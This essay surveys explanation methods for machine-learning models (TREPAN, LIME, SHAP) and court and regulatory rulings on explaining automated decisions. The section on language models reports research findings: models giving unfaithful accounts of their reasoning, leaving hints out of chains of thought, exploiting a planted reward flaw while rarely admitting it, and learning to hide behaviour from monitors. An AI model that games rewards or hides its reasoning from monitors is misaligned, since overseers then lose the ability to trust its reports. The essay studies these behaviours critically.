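The second dimension matters a lot in practice. Some methods derive rules for each neuron and chain them together. These methods need shortcuts because the number of input combinations doubles with each yes-or-no input to a neuron. Other methods treat the network as a black box and work only from its inputs and outputs.

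Andrews and colleagues judged rules by four criteria. Accuracy is how often the rules are right. Fidelity is how often they give the same answer as the network. Consistency means that rules extracted after different training runs classify cases the same way. Comprehensibility is usually a count of the rules and their conditions. Fidelity is weaker than faithfulness because it compares only the answers, not how the network and the rules reach them.

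TREPAN is a well-known method of the black-box kind. Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, describe how it builds a decision tree that imitates a network:

1. The program runs the training cases through the network and labels each one with the network's answer, whether or not that answer is correct.
2. It looks for the question that best separates the cases with different labels. The question can take the form "are at least two of these three conditions true?"
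3. It considers at least 1,000 cases before settling on a question. If too few training cases reach that point in the tree, it invents more that fit the earlier answers and asks the network to label them.
4. It extends the branch where it can gain most agreement. If 40% of cases reach one branch and the tree disagrees with the network on 10% of them, that branch scores 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04. A branch that only 10% of cases reach, with disagreement on half of them, scores 0.05, so the program extends it first.
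5. It stops extending a branch when nearly all the cases there get the same answer from the network, and it stops altogether at a size limit, which Craven and Shavlik set at 15 questions.

An ordinary decision-tree program has fewer cases to learn from as it moves down the tree. TREPAN avoids this problem because it can always query the network about more cases. In *Neural methods of knowledge extraction*, an overview of the field, Duch concludes that anyone who needs rules and has an accurate black box should query it this way.

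Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on four tasks and compared it with C4.5, a program that grows trees directly from the data:

| Task | Network's accuracy | C4.5 tree's accuracy | TREPAN tree's accuracy | TREPAN's agreement with the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| Promoters (a type of DNA sequence) | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
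| Votes in Congress | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

The TREPAN trees were more accurate than the C4.5 trees on every task, although the difference on promoters was not statistically significant. They were also small. For protein-coding DNA, TREPAN needed 10 questions on average and C4.5 needed 155.

The trees are less impressive as descriptions of the networks. On promoters, the tree gave a different answer from the network in one case out of seven. A rule can also agree with a network most of the time without explaining anything about it. If a network predicts "no arrest" for 90% of defendants, a rule that always predicts "no arrest" agrees with it 90% of the time.

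Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, noticed that researchers were pursuing two goals that can conflict, getting an accurate, readable model and understanding the network itself. Suppose a network is right about 90 patients out of 100, and the rules extracted from it are right about 95. The rules must then disagree with the network on at least five patients. They would suit a hospital that wants a good readable model, but an investigator who wants to know why the network fails needs rules that copy its mistakes. Zhou therefore recommended dropping fidelity, meaning agreement with the network, as a criterion for the first goal and accuracy for the second.

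El Mekkaoui and colleagues found that research on rule extraction declined after the 1990s and that most of the methods suit only networks with few layers. The research has revived with the recent interest in explaining larger networks. Of the 81 methods they reviewed, 78 try to explain a whole network. The best-known modern methods explain one decision at a time, which is easier.

### LIME: a simple model around one case

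LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced, assumes that a complicated model may behave simply in the neighbourhood of a single case. It makes altered copies of the case, gets the model's output for each, and fits a weighted sum to the results. Copies that resemble the original count for more. In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

Here f is the black box and z is an altered copy. The penalty Ω keeps g short, for example by limiting it to ten words of a document. The weight π(z) is exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between the copy and the original, and σ controls how quickly the weight falls as D grows.

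The loan model shows what comes out. Its scores are 0.1 for neither problem, 0.3 for high debt (x₁) alone, 0.4 for a missed payment (x₂) alone and 1.0 for both. To explain the 1.0, suppose σ is such that changing one input cuts a copy's weight to a third, and changing both cuts it to a ninth. The best-fitting sum is then

g = −0.125 + 0.5x₁ + 0.6x₂

LIME would assign 0.5 to the debt and 0.6 to the missed payment. If it weighted all four applicants equally, it would assign 0.4 and 0.5. The loan model does not determine which weighting is right.

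Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether LIME is faithful by applying it to readable models, where they could see which words each model used. They trained these models to classify reviews of books and DVDs using at most ten words per review. On average, LIME recovered more than 90% of the words that the models had used. This is good evidence for simple models, but the same check can't be done on large networks because the correct explanation isn't known. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful weighted sum if a model is highly irregular even close to the case being explained.

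"Why Should I Trust You?" tested whether explanations help people find faults. One model classified messages from internet discussion groups as being about Christianity or atheism. It was 94% accurate on test messages but relied on irrelevant words such as "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training messages, almost all of them about atheism. On web pages from elsewhere, its accuracy fell to 57%. A version trained on cleaned data scored lower on the test messages (89%) but higher on the web pages (69%). People who compared the two models' explanations were good at picking the one that did better on the web pages.

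In another experiment, the researchers deliberately built a bad model that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Ten of the students trusted the model before seeing any explanations and only three did afterwards, while the number who mentioned snow as a possible factor rose from 12 to 25. Answering the same questions twice might explain some of that change, but probably not all of it. The fault was also unusually easy to recognise once the explanation highlighted it.

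### Shapley values: sharing out a score

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. To explain a model's output, the method adds the inputs one at a time, records how much each addition changes the score, and averages over every possible order. For input i, out of M inputs, the formula is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ f(S with i) − f(S) ]

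The sum runs over every set S of the other inputs, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The factorials count the orders in which exactly those inputs come before i.

For the applicant with both problems, the baseline is an applicant with neither (both inputs at 0), whose score is 0.1. There are only two orders:

| Order | Change due to debt | Change due to missed payment |
|---|---|---|
| Debt first | 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 | 1.0 − 0.3 = 0.7 |
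| Missed payment first | 1.0 − 0.4 = 0.6 | 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.5 |

The two values sum to 0.9, the difference between this applicant's score and the baseline. But they don't show that 0.4 of the score arises only when both problems are present. The method splits that 0.4 evenly, so a model with no neuron, 0.1 + 0.4x₁ + 0.5x₂, would produce the same two values.

The difference matters to the applicant. Suppose the bank lends to anyone who scores below 0.5. An applicant who reads the Shapley values as the effect of fixing each problem would expect paying off the debt to lower the score from 1.0 to 0.6, which is still too high. The score would actually fall to 0.4, and the bank would approve the loan.

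Lundberg and Lee showed that, among methods that give each input a share of the output, only Shapley values satisfy three reasonable conditions: the shares and the baseline must add up to the output, an absent input must get nothing, and an input's share must not fall if the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much as before in every combination of the other inputs. LIME's result for the loan applicant breaks the first condition, because −0.125 + 0.5 + 0.6 is 0.975 and the output is 1.0. The theorem makes Shapley values a principled way to divide a score, but it does not show that the applicant needs a divided score.

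SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's version for machine learning, usually takes the average output over a set of other cases as its baseline. It estimates the values from a sample of combinations, because there are usually too many to try.

### Why the methods disagree

The loan model is simple enough to compare several ways of measuring how much each problem contributed:

| Measure | Debt | Missed payment |
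|---|---|---|
| Add the problem to an applicant with neither | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Shapley value | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| LIME, with the weights above | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Remove the problem from this applicant | 0.6 | 0.7 |

These calculations are all correct, but they measure different things. Their results differ only because the two problems interact. For a plain weighted sum, all four rows would be the same.

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work, and 21 of them (84%) had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. One recalled a refused loan where, in one method's explanation, bankruptcy counted towards the refusal, while in another's it counted against it.

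Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods, including LIME and SHAP, on several kinds of data. For a network with only seven inputs, trained on the COMPAS records, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in roughly opposite orders for some defendants. The methods disagreed more on news articles, where each word is an input. LIME and SHAP agreed closely on images when both worked with patches instead of single pixels.

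The researchers also showed data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to decide. An institution could exploit such conflicts by choosing whichever method gives the most acceptable reasons.

### What a share of the score cannot reveal

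People often use these methods to predict what would happen if an input changed. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that some of them can be no better than guessing at this. The theorem covers any method whose shares add up to the difference from a baseline and which treats each input separately when the inputs do not interact. Such methods include SHAP and Integrated Gradients, another popular technique.

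Suppose a model scores applicants' risk on income alone and gives one applicant 0.5, when the average score is 0.4. An explanation that divides this difference among the model's inputs attributes all 0.1 to income. It would do so whether a small rise in the applicant's income raised the score or lowered it. The attribution depends on how the model scores other applicants with quite different incomes, but the applicant needs to know how the score changes at incomes near their own.

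Bilodeau and colleagues consider a user who sees only an input's share and tries to tell two kinds of model apart, such as those whose output rises with the input and those whose output falls. Whatever rule the user adopts, the guaranteed success rates for the two kinds add up to at most 100%, a total that a coin flip also reaches, with 50% for each.

The theorem applies only when inputs can take many values and the class of models is flexible enough to include awkward cases, as neural networks are. It does not apply to the loan model's two yes-or-no inputs, and SHAP is reliable for plain weighted sums. The theorem also describes the worst case, so explanations of trained networks might have been more reliable. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on eight standard datasets and found that SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing there too. LIME and other methods that focus on nearby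 cases sometimes did better on simple tables, but no method did much better than chance on images.

The mistake has practical consequences. Bilodeau and colleagues cite researchers who took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility rules for a clinical trial had no effect on the measured benefit of treatment. They suggest testing the model directly instead. The bank can find out whether more income would help an applicant by submitting the same application with a higher income, as many times as it likes.

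### Models built to mislead

The owner of a model may also want its explanations to be wrong. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built models that decided purely by race or sex but whose explanations looked innocent. LIME ranked a harmless input as the most important for every test case in two of the three datasets, and for 91% of cases in the third. SHAP did so for 84% to 100% of cases, although it was harder to fool when the models used two harmless inputs to hide the bias.

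The researchers designed their models to produce misleading LIME and SHAP explanations, so these results do not suggest that ordinary models do the same. The results still mean that a regulator cannot clear a company of discrimination based on these explanations alone. In this case, an auditor who simply compared the decisions for each group would have seen the discrimination at once, because the models based those decisions only on race or sex.

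### The case for imperfect explanations

Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, accept that these methods only approximate what a model does. Like Zerilli and colleagues, they reply that people's explanations of their own judgements are imperfect too. They also cite evidence of practical benefits from two studies. In one, by Senoner and colleagues, radiologists looking for lung lesions were 4.7 percentage points more accurate when the AI highlighted the parts of the X-ray that had influenced it than with the black box alone. The radiologists were also more likely to follow the AI when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong. In the other, explanations made people better at predicting how changing a model's inputs would change its output.

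But Hatherley and colleagues also describe studies in which explanations made people more inclined to accept an AI's answer uncritically, or made the combined performance of people and AI worse. In another study, empty explanations increased people's trust about as much as real ones. A hospital therefore needs to test an explanation tool with its own doctors, just as it would test the model.

The radiologists' improvement is evidence that the highlighting was useful, but it doesn't show that the highlighting was faithful to what the network did. A highlighted patch could lead a radiologist to a lesion even if the network had relied on something else in the image. That may be enough for the patient, but an engineer who wants to know whether the network will work with a new scanner needs to know what it relied on.

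*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) offers a related defence based on science, where false models can produce real understanding. It argues that an imperfect approximation of a model can still justify scientific conclusions. A physicist who ignores friction, for example, learns a great deal about falling objects. But the physicist knows what the simplification leaves out and roughly when it will matter, while a person reading a LIME explanation usually does not. As a partial remedy, Ribeiro and colleagues suggest reporting how well the simple model fits the nearby cases. In the loan example, LIME's sum is off by 0.025 for the actual application but by 0.225 for an applicant with neither problem. Reporting these errors would at least warn a reader that the inputs interact.

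*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) instead trains models so that explanation methods agree about them. It treats explanations as one signal to use alongside other checks. Agreement does not guarantee that an explanation is right, since two methods can miss the same thing. But removing the neuron from the loan model would make all the methods agree, so training for agreement may sometimes help by making the model simpler.

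*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, the 2026 paper that introduced Steerling-8B, acknowledges that after-the-fact methods can succeed. But it argues that nothing guarantees they will, because ordinary training rewards a model only for good predictions, not for having parts that people can use to explain them. It adds that even a faithful explanation can be arbitrary, since an equally accurate model might have a different one. This is a serious problem for a researcher who hopes to learn about a disease from a model, but it matters less to a rejected applicant who wants to know about the particular model the bank used.

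### Language models that explain themselves

A language model can give a fluent but wrong account of its own reasoning. When Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, they found two main routes working in parallel. One estimated the size of the sum, and the other worked out that the last digit must be 5 because 6 and 9 make 15. Together they gave 95. But when the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in schools, in which you add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the one, and then add the tens.

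Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Claude learned to explain addition from text written by people, and learned to do addition separately, by getting answers right during training. Nothing in the training required the explanation to match the method. TREPAN's measure of fidelity could not detect the mismatch, because carrying the one also gives 95, and gives the right answer to every other sum. The researchers found the mismatch only by looking at the activations.

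Claude gave that explanation after it had answered. A chain of thought is more promising because the model writes it before answering and can use it to reach the answer, but it could still leave out something important. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) tested this by giving models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A. If a model changed its answer to match the hint, it had probably used the hint. The researchers checked whether the chain of thought in these cases mentioned the hint.

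Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of such cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. The chains of thought that left it out tended to be longer than the ones that mentioned it, and some contained elaborate arguments for the hinted answer.

In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on tasks with a planted flaw that let it earn full marks for wrong answers. The model learned to exploit the flaw more than 99% of the time, but in most versions of the experiment it mentioned doing so in fewer than 2% of cases.

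These hints were easy to use, and a model can copy a suggested answer without writing anything down, but harder tasks may be different. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes text that merely rationalises an answer from text that the model needs in order to compute it. In experiments where the unwanted behaviour was difficult enough to require several steps of working, the models' chains of thought showed it. The models could learn to hide it, but only with substantial help, such as detailed human-written instructions or repeated training against the monitor.

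*Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought* (2026) tested whether models can control what they write while reasoning. Models were told to solve problems while following an instruction such as avoiding a particular word, and they followed these instructions much less often in their chains of thought than in their final answers. This is reassuring for anyone who monitors chains of thought, because a model that cannot control its chain of thought will have trouble disguising it. But it does not show that the chain of thought is complete, since the models in Anthropic's test might have left out the hint without trying to conceal it.

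A chain of thought is therefore better evidence of a problem than of its absence. If a model writes that it plans to cheat on a test, its developer has good reason to investigate. But the model may have used a shortcut even when the text contains nothing suspicious, because it may not have needed to write the shortcut down.

### Choosing an explanation for a purpose

The right explanation depends on what someone intends to do with it, and on whether they can check it:

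| Purpose | What to use | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Find faults in a model | LIME, SHAP or extracted rules | Test each suspicion by changing the input or examining the data |
| Tell an applicant how to get a loan | A counterfactual, such as "without the debt, your score would be 0.4" | Submit the altered application |
| Get a readable model | A tree extracted by TREPAN | Test the tree itself on new cases, then use it instead of the network |
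| Help a doctor use a model's answers | Highlighted images | Measure whether doctors make better decisions with them |
| Catch misbehaviour by a language model | Its chain of thought | Look for other evidence when the text seems harmless |
| Find out how a network calculates | Its weights and activations | Change the activations and see whether the output changes as predicted |

Certifying that a model has no serious fault is much harder than any of these. LIME can reveal that a model relies on snow in one photograph, but an inspector who reads 100 explanations has checked only 100 cases. An accurate explanation may also fail to justify a decision. A counterfactual can correctly show that a defendant's risk score would have been lower with fewer previous arrests, but it doesn't show whether the model should have counted those arrests at all.

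## May an institution rely on a model it cannot explain?

Courts usually face this question after someone has lost a job, the chance of probation, or something else because of a score. The person asks why, and the institution cannot answer because the model is either secret or too complex to explain. A rule that solves one of these problems may not solve the other.

### Eric Loomis's risk score

Prosecutors in Wisconsin accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. Loomis denied it, but pleaded guilty to fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the judge received a report with three COMPAS scores, all of which put Loomis at high risk of reoffending. The report warned that the scores were not intended to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether someone goes to prison. The judge nevertheless ruled out probation, citing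 the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and "the risk assessment tools that have been utilized".

Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. Defendants have a constitutional due process right to be sentenced on accurate information. He argued that he could not check the score's accuracy because Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, treated the formula as a trade secret. He also objected that the scores described groups of offenders instead of him, and that they took gender into account.

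In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court unanimously rejected these arguments. Loomis had relied on a death-penalty case in which the judge used a report that the defence had not fully seen. The court said his case was different because he had access to the same scores the judge saw and could challenge them with other evidence. He could also check a list of 21 questions and answers about his record, including an answer that put his previous arrests at 12.

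That list protects a defendant against errors in the inputs. If a clerk had typed 22 arrests instead of 12, Loomis could have corrected the number. But if the formula gave arrests twice the weight they deserved, he had no way to find out.

The argument over gender shows how little anyone in court knew about the COMPAS formula. Loomis believed it counted being male as a risk factor. The state believed it assessed men and women in the same way and then compared each person with others of the same sex. Neither side could prove its account, and the court did not establish which was right before approving the use of gender because it "promotes accuracy".

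The court did restrict how judges may use the scores. A score cannot determine the length of a sentence or whether someone goes to prison, and it cannot be the deciding factor in whether an offender can safely live under supervision. Any report that contains COMPAS scores must also warn the judge that:

- the company has cited trade secrecy to avoid disclosing how it weighs the factors
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has validated it on people in Wisconsin
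- some studies have raised the question of whether it disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk
- such tools need constant monitoring and adjustment as populations change

The court expected these warnings to help judges decide how much weight to give a score. They give a judge reason to be wary but do not show whether a particular defendant's score is too high or too low.

*Algorithmic Injustice* (Freeman, 2016) argues that the Wisconsin Supreme Court failed to protect defendants' due process rights in *State v. Eric L. Loomis*. According to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016), the developer of COMPAS said he had not designed it for sentencing. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who joined the ruling, wrote in a concurring opinion that she would require sentencing judges to put a meaningful process of reasoning about such tools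 on the record. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2017 (SCOTUSblog, *Loomis v. Wisconsin*), which left the ruling in place without endorsing it.

The weakest part of the ruling is its reliance on the sentencing judge's statement that the sentence would have been the same without the score. If that is true, the score did Loomis no harm. But the court also praised COMPAS for giving judges more complete information, and information is useful to a judge only if it sometimes changes a sentence. When it does, the defendant needs to be able to check the score.

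Rudin's evidence suggests that the COMPAS formula is simple, so a defence expert could probably have followed it if the court had ordered Northpointe to disclose it in confidence. The case therefore offers little guidance on models that no expert can follow.

### The Houston teachers

A federal court in Texas was stricter about secrecy a year later. Between 2011 and 2015, Houston's school district rated many of its teachers partly with a program called EVAAS, which estimates how much a teacher's students improve on standardised tests compared with the state average. The software company SAS calculated the scores and kept its method secret from both the teachers and the district.

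EVAAS divides each teacher's score by its standard error, a measure of how uncertain the score is, and puts any teacher whose result is below −2 in the bottom category. If the standard error is 2, a teacher who scores −4.02 gets −2.01 and is placed in that category, while one who scores −3.98 gets −1.99 and is not. The consequences could be serious, because the district aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective and had made low scores an official reason not to renew a contract.

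The teachers' union and nine teachers sued the district, which asked the court to rule in its favour without a trial. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), Judge Stephen Smith of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas refused to rule for the district on the claim that teachers had no fair way to contest their scores.

Smith relied on a case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs for drug use after a laboratory destroyed their urine samples. The controllers could question the laboratory's director but could not have the samples retested, and an appeals court held that this violated due process. The Houston teachers were in a similar position. The district admitted that it never checked the scores it received from SAS and that a teacher who tried to reproduce one would fail. The teachers' expert had also failed,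 despite having much more access to the code than any teacher.

A teacher would also need other teachers' data. Suppose, in a much simplified version of EVAAS, that five teachers each get a score equal to their class's progress minus the average progress of the five classes. If someone records one class's progress as 20 points instead of 10, the average rises by 2, and the other four teachers each lose 2 points. Smith called this the "house-of-cards fragility" of the system. The district had told teachers that it would not promptly correct a mistake in one score, because it would have to pay for the whole analysis again and everyone else's results might change.

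The district argued that due process did not give the teachers a right to put SAS out of business by exposing its secrets. Smith agreed that SAS could keep its secrets. But he wrote that if a public agency makes high-stakes decisions with secret algorithms that people cannot fairly contest, the remedy is to overturn the policy "while leaving the trade secrets intact".

The district won on the other claims, including that EVAAS was too unreliable to be a rational way of judging teachers. The Constitution sets a low standard for rationality, and Smith held that governments may use "blunt tools". Under the ruling, a district may therefore use a poor measure of teaching, but not one whose calculation teachers cannot check.

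Checking a calculation is much easier than understanding a model. Smith defined an accurate score as one that SAS had calculated correctly by its own method from the right data. A teacher's expert who had all the data and software could confirm a score from a network with trillions of weights by running the network again, without knowing how it worked. The case therefore concerned secrecy, as *Loomis* did, and an open but incomprehensible model could pass Smith's test.

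The facts explain part of the difference between the two rulings. Some Houston teachers were told by letter that they were being dismissed for low scores, whereas the Wisconsin court believed that Loomis's score had not been decisive. But Loomis could not verify the calculation any better than the teachers could.

Smith's ruling allowed the claim to go forward but did not decide it. The district had already ended its contract with SAS in 2016, and the parties later settled. According to the AFT, the national teachers' union, the district agreed to restrict its use of such scores and to pay $237,000 in legal costs.

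### Reasons for refusing a loan

American lenders have a more definite duty under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which requires them to give specific reasons to applicants they refuse. Regulation B, which sets out the details, does not let a lender give "failed to achieve a qualifying score" as the reason. The reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered and include any principal factor, even one whose connection with credit looks odd, such as the age of the applicant's car. But the lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

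Regulation B applies equally to a secret scorecard and to a network that nobody can follow. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that administers it, confirmed this in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022). A lender cannot defend itself by saying that it does not understand its own model, and it may not use a model too complex for it to give accurate reasons. The circular did not ban black boxes as such. In a footnote, the CFPB acknowledged that some lenders rely on after-the-fact explanations, but added that lenders must be able to validate those explanations, which "may not be possible with less interpretable models".

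Lenders often take the reasons in their refusal letters from a checklist in the bureau's sample letters. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) told them not to rely on the checklist when its reasons were inaccurate or too vague. BH Law PLLC's *CFPB Circular 2023-03* repeats one of the bureau's examples, in which a model refuses someone because of their profession. A letter that gave the reason as "insufficient projected income" would probably not be specific enough. It would also mislead the applicant, who might well be refused again after working longer hours in the same job.

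The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. In its Federal Register notice (2025), the bureau explains that it now wants to issue guidance only where this is necessary and reduces the burden on companies, and that it is cutting back its enforcement. It describes the withdrawal as "not necessarily final". Liput (2026), in *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, reports that the bureau issued a "Circular 2026-03" with much the same message in May 2026, but the report may be mistaken, because the number and content closely resemble those of the withdrawn Circular 2022-03.

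The duty still applies. The National Consumer Law Center (2025) points out that the withdrawal did not change the Act, Regulation B or its official interpretations, and that the bureau did not criticise the reasoning in either circular. Complexity is still no excuse under the regulation's wording, but lenders have less reason to expect the bureau to act against them.

Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists three later changes by the bureau that took effect on 21 July 2026. None concerns the notice of reasons. One removed the "effects test", under which a lender could be liable for a practice that disproportionately harmed one group, even unintentionally. This makes the notices more important, but they are a poor substitute for the test because a single letter cannot show that a practice harms one group more than others.

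Crosman (2026), in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*, reports that from 1 January 2027 banks in Colorado must tell customers when AI affects decisions about them, show them all the data used to refuse them a loan or account, and let them correct mistakes. Like the list of questions in *Loomis*, these rules help people whose data are wrong more than people whose data are correct but whom the model misjudges.

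### The European right to an explanation

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a computer alone makes an important decision about them. Lawyers disagreed for years about what this meant. The regulation mentions a right to an explanation of the decision reached only in its preamble, which is not binding.

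Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued in 2017 that people were entitled only to a general description of how a system works. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied that information is meaningful only if it helps people use their rights, including the right to contest a decision. Under the first view, a bank could tell every rejected applicant that it considers debts and missed payments, whereas the second would require it to explain how those factors affected each applicant's score.

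The EU's Court of Justice dealt with a related loophole in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that banks use to decide on loans. If only the bank counts as making a decision, it has to explain a formula it has never seen, and the agency that knows the formula does not. Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that the Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. Under that rule, Houston's arrangement with SAS would not have let SAS avoid the question. But the judgment left open how much an agency has to tell people.

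The Court took up that question in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), usually known as *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A phone company refused CK a mobile contract because an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet came out negative. CK asked how the agency had reached that result. An Austrian court ruled that the agency had broken the GDPR by failing to provide meaningful information, or at least to give adequate reasons why it could not. The court in Vienna that had to enforce this ruling did not know what the agency had to disclose, so in February 2022 it asked the Court of Justice, which answered three years later.

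The Court of Justice of the European Union requires the agency to describe "the procedure and principles actually applied". According to Mondaq's *Signposts from Luxembourg*, the description must let people understand which of their data the agency used and how. It does not have to include the algorithm, and the Court did not think a complicated formula would count as an explanation. The Court suggested that an agency might satisfy the duty by telling people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. The law firm Stibbe, in *CJEU confirms "right of explanation"*, reads the judgment as settling the old dispute over whether such a right exists in favour of the right.

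Dun & Bradstreet had also relied on trade secrecy. datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring* describes an Austrian rule that generally denied people access to information if disclosure would endanger a trade secret. The Court found this rule incompatible with the GDPR. A company that claims secrecy must instead show the disputed material to a regulator or judge, who weighs both sides' interests and decides what the person may see. Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* notes that these proceedings can be held in private.

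A closed hearing would have helped in Loomis, where the problem was secrecy. It helps much less when a model is opaque because of its size, since a judge who receives billions of weights in confidence can't follow them any better than the applicant could.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act extends the right to some decisions that a person ultimately makes. It covers systems the Act classes as high-risk, including those that assess creditworthiness. Anyone significantly and adversely affected by a decision based on such a system can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A bank could not avoid giving these explanations by having an employee approve each refusal. The article applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

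Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the Act's main rules on high-risk systems. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so postponing those rules would not by itself change its date. But some of those rules determine which systems count as high-risk, and without them it may be unclear which decisions Article 86 covers.

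### Whether a lawful explanation has to be faithful

Suppose the bank replaces its seven-weight formula with a network that nobody can follow but that gives the same four scores. An applicant with high debt and a missed payment scores 1.0 and gets a refusal. What the bank would owe that applicant depends on the rule (the two American court rulings would apply only if it were a public agency):

| Rule | What the applicant must get | Can the bank provide it without following the network? |
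|---|---|---|
| *Loomis* | The score, the inputs and a warning about the model's limits | Yes |
| The Houston ruling | A way to check that the score was calculated correctly | Yes, by releasing the software and data |
| Regulation B | The main reasons, here the debt and the missed payment | Yes, if it can confirm that these inputs produced the score |
| GDPR, after *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* | Which data the bank used and how, possibly including that the score would have been 0.4 without the debt | Probably, by submitting altered applications |
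| Article 86 | The network's role in the refusal and the main elements of the decision | Probably |

None of these rules clearly requires a faithful explanation. The statement about the 0.4 accurately describes the model's behaviour but not the computation behind it, which a loan applicant rarely needs to know.

Regulation B comes closest to requiring faithfulness, because the factors in the lender's refusal letter must be the ones the model scored. This is a serious obstacle to explaining a network with a simpler model that imitates it. If the simpler model wrongly explained one decision in ten, as in Rudin's illustration, the lender would send unlawful letters to a tenth of the people it refused.

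But even accurate letters can differ, because the official interpretations of Regulation B accept more than one way of choosing the main reasons. A lender can look for the factors on which an applicant fell furthest below people who barely qualified, or furthest below all applicants. Suppose someone gets 10 points for income and 15 for credit history:

| | Income | Credit history |
|---|---|---|
| This applicant | 10 | 15 |
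| Average of people who barely qualified | 20 | 22 |
| Average of all applicants | 18 | 26 |

Compared with people who barely qualified, the applicant is 10 points short on income and 7 on credit history, so income is the main reason for the refusal. Compared with all applicants, they are 8 points short on income and 11 on credit history, so credit history is the main reason. Both answers are correct, so the lender can choose which reason to give even with a scorecard that only adds up points. With a neural network, the disagreements that Krishna and colleagues found between explanation methods would give the lender more choice.

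Applicants cannot detect false reasons by themselves, because each sees only one letter and cannot query the model. A regulator could detect them by taking 500 refusals, having the bank rescore each one with the factor named in the letter changed, and checking whether the score improves. If the score barely moves in 50 cases, those 50 letters are probably wrong. The test needs only black-box access. It would also help to expose models built to mislead, like those of Slack and colleagues, because changing the harmless input named in the letter would have little effect on the score.

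### What explanations cost institutions

Institutions have reasonable objections to explaining their models, though not every objection applies to every kind of explanation. Courts have considered trade secrecy most closely. A rival that obtained SAS's method, for example, could sell the same service without paying to develop it. The three courts protected such secrets in different ways. In Wisconsin, the company could keep its method secret and the judge could still use the score. In Houston, the company could keep its secret, but the district could not use the scores to dismiss people. In the EU, a judge or regulator can examine the secret in private and still order an explanation for the person affected. The European approach gives up the least, since it protects the company from competitors and still allows the customer some explanation.

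The risk of gaming is a better argument against publishing a whole formula than against giving reasons, and its strength depends on whether people can fake the inputs. An applicant who learns that debt lowered their chances and pays it off becomes a safer borrower, unlike Kroll's applicant who borrows a suit. Lenders can check debts and missed payments in credit records, but COMPAS also asks defendants about things like their friends' drug use, and a defendant who knew how much that answer counted would have a strong reason to lie.

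American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1976, and credit scoring has flourished in that time. This is good evidence that lenders can disclose their main reasons and stay in business, but not that they could do the same if they had to publish their formulas, which the Act has never required.

Explanations vary widely in cost. A bank can calculate a counterfactual for a rejected applicant with a few extra queries, at almost no cost. Validating an explanation method for a large network takes skilled staff, and the method's errors may be hard to find. Correcting one score in Houston was unusually expensive because it meant recalculating all of them, but that was a consequence of the system the district had chosen. Smith was troubled that the district put cost ahead of accuracy.

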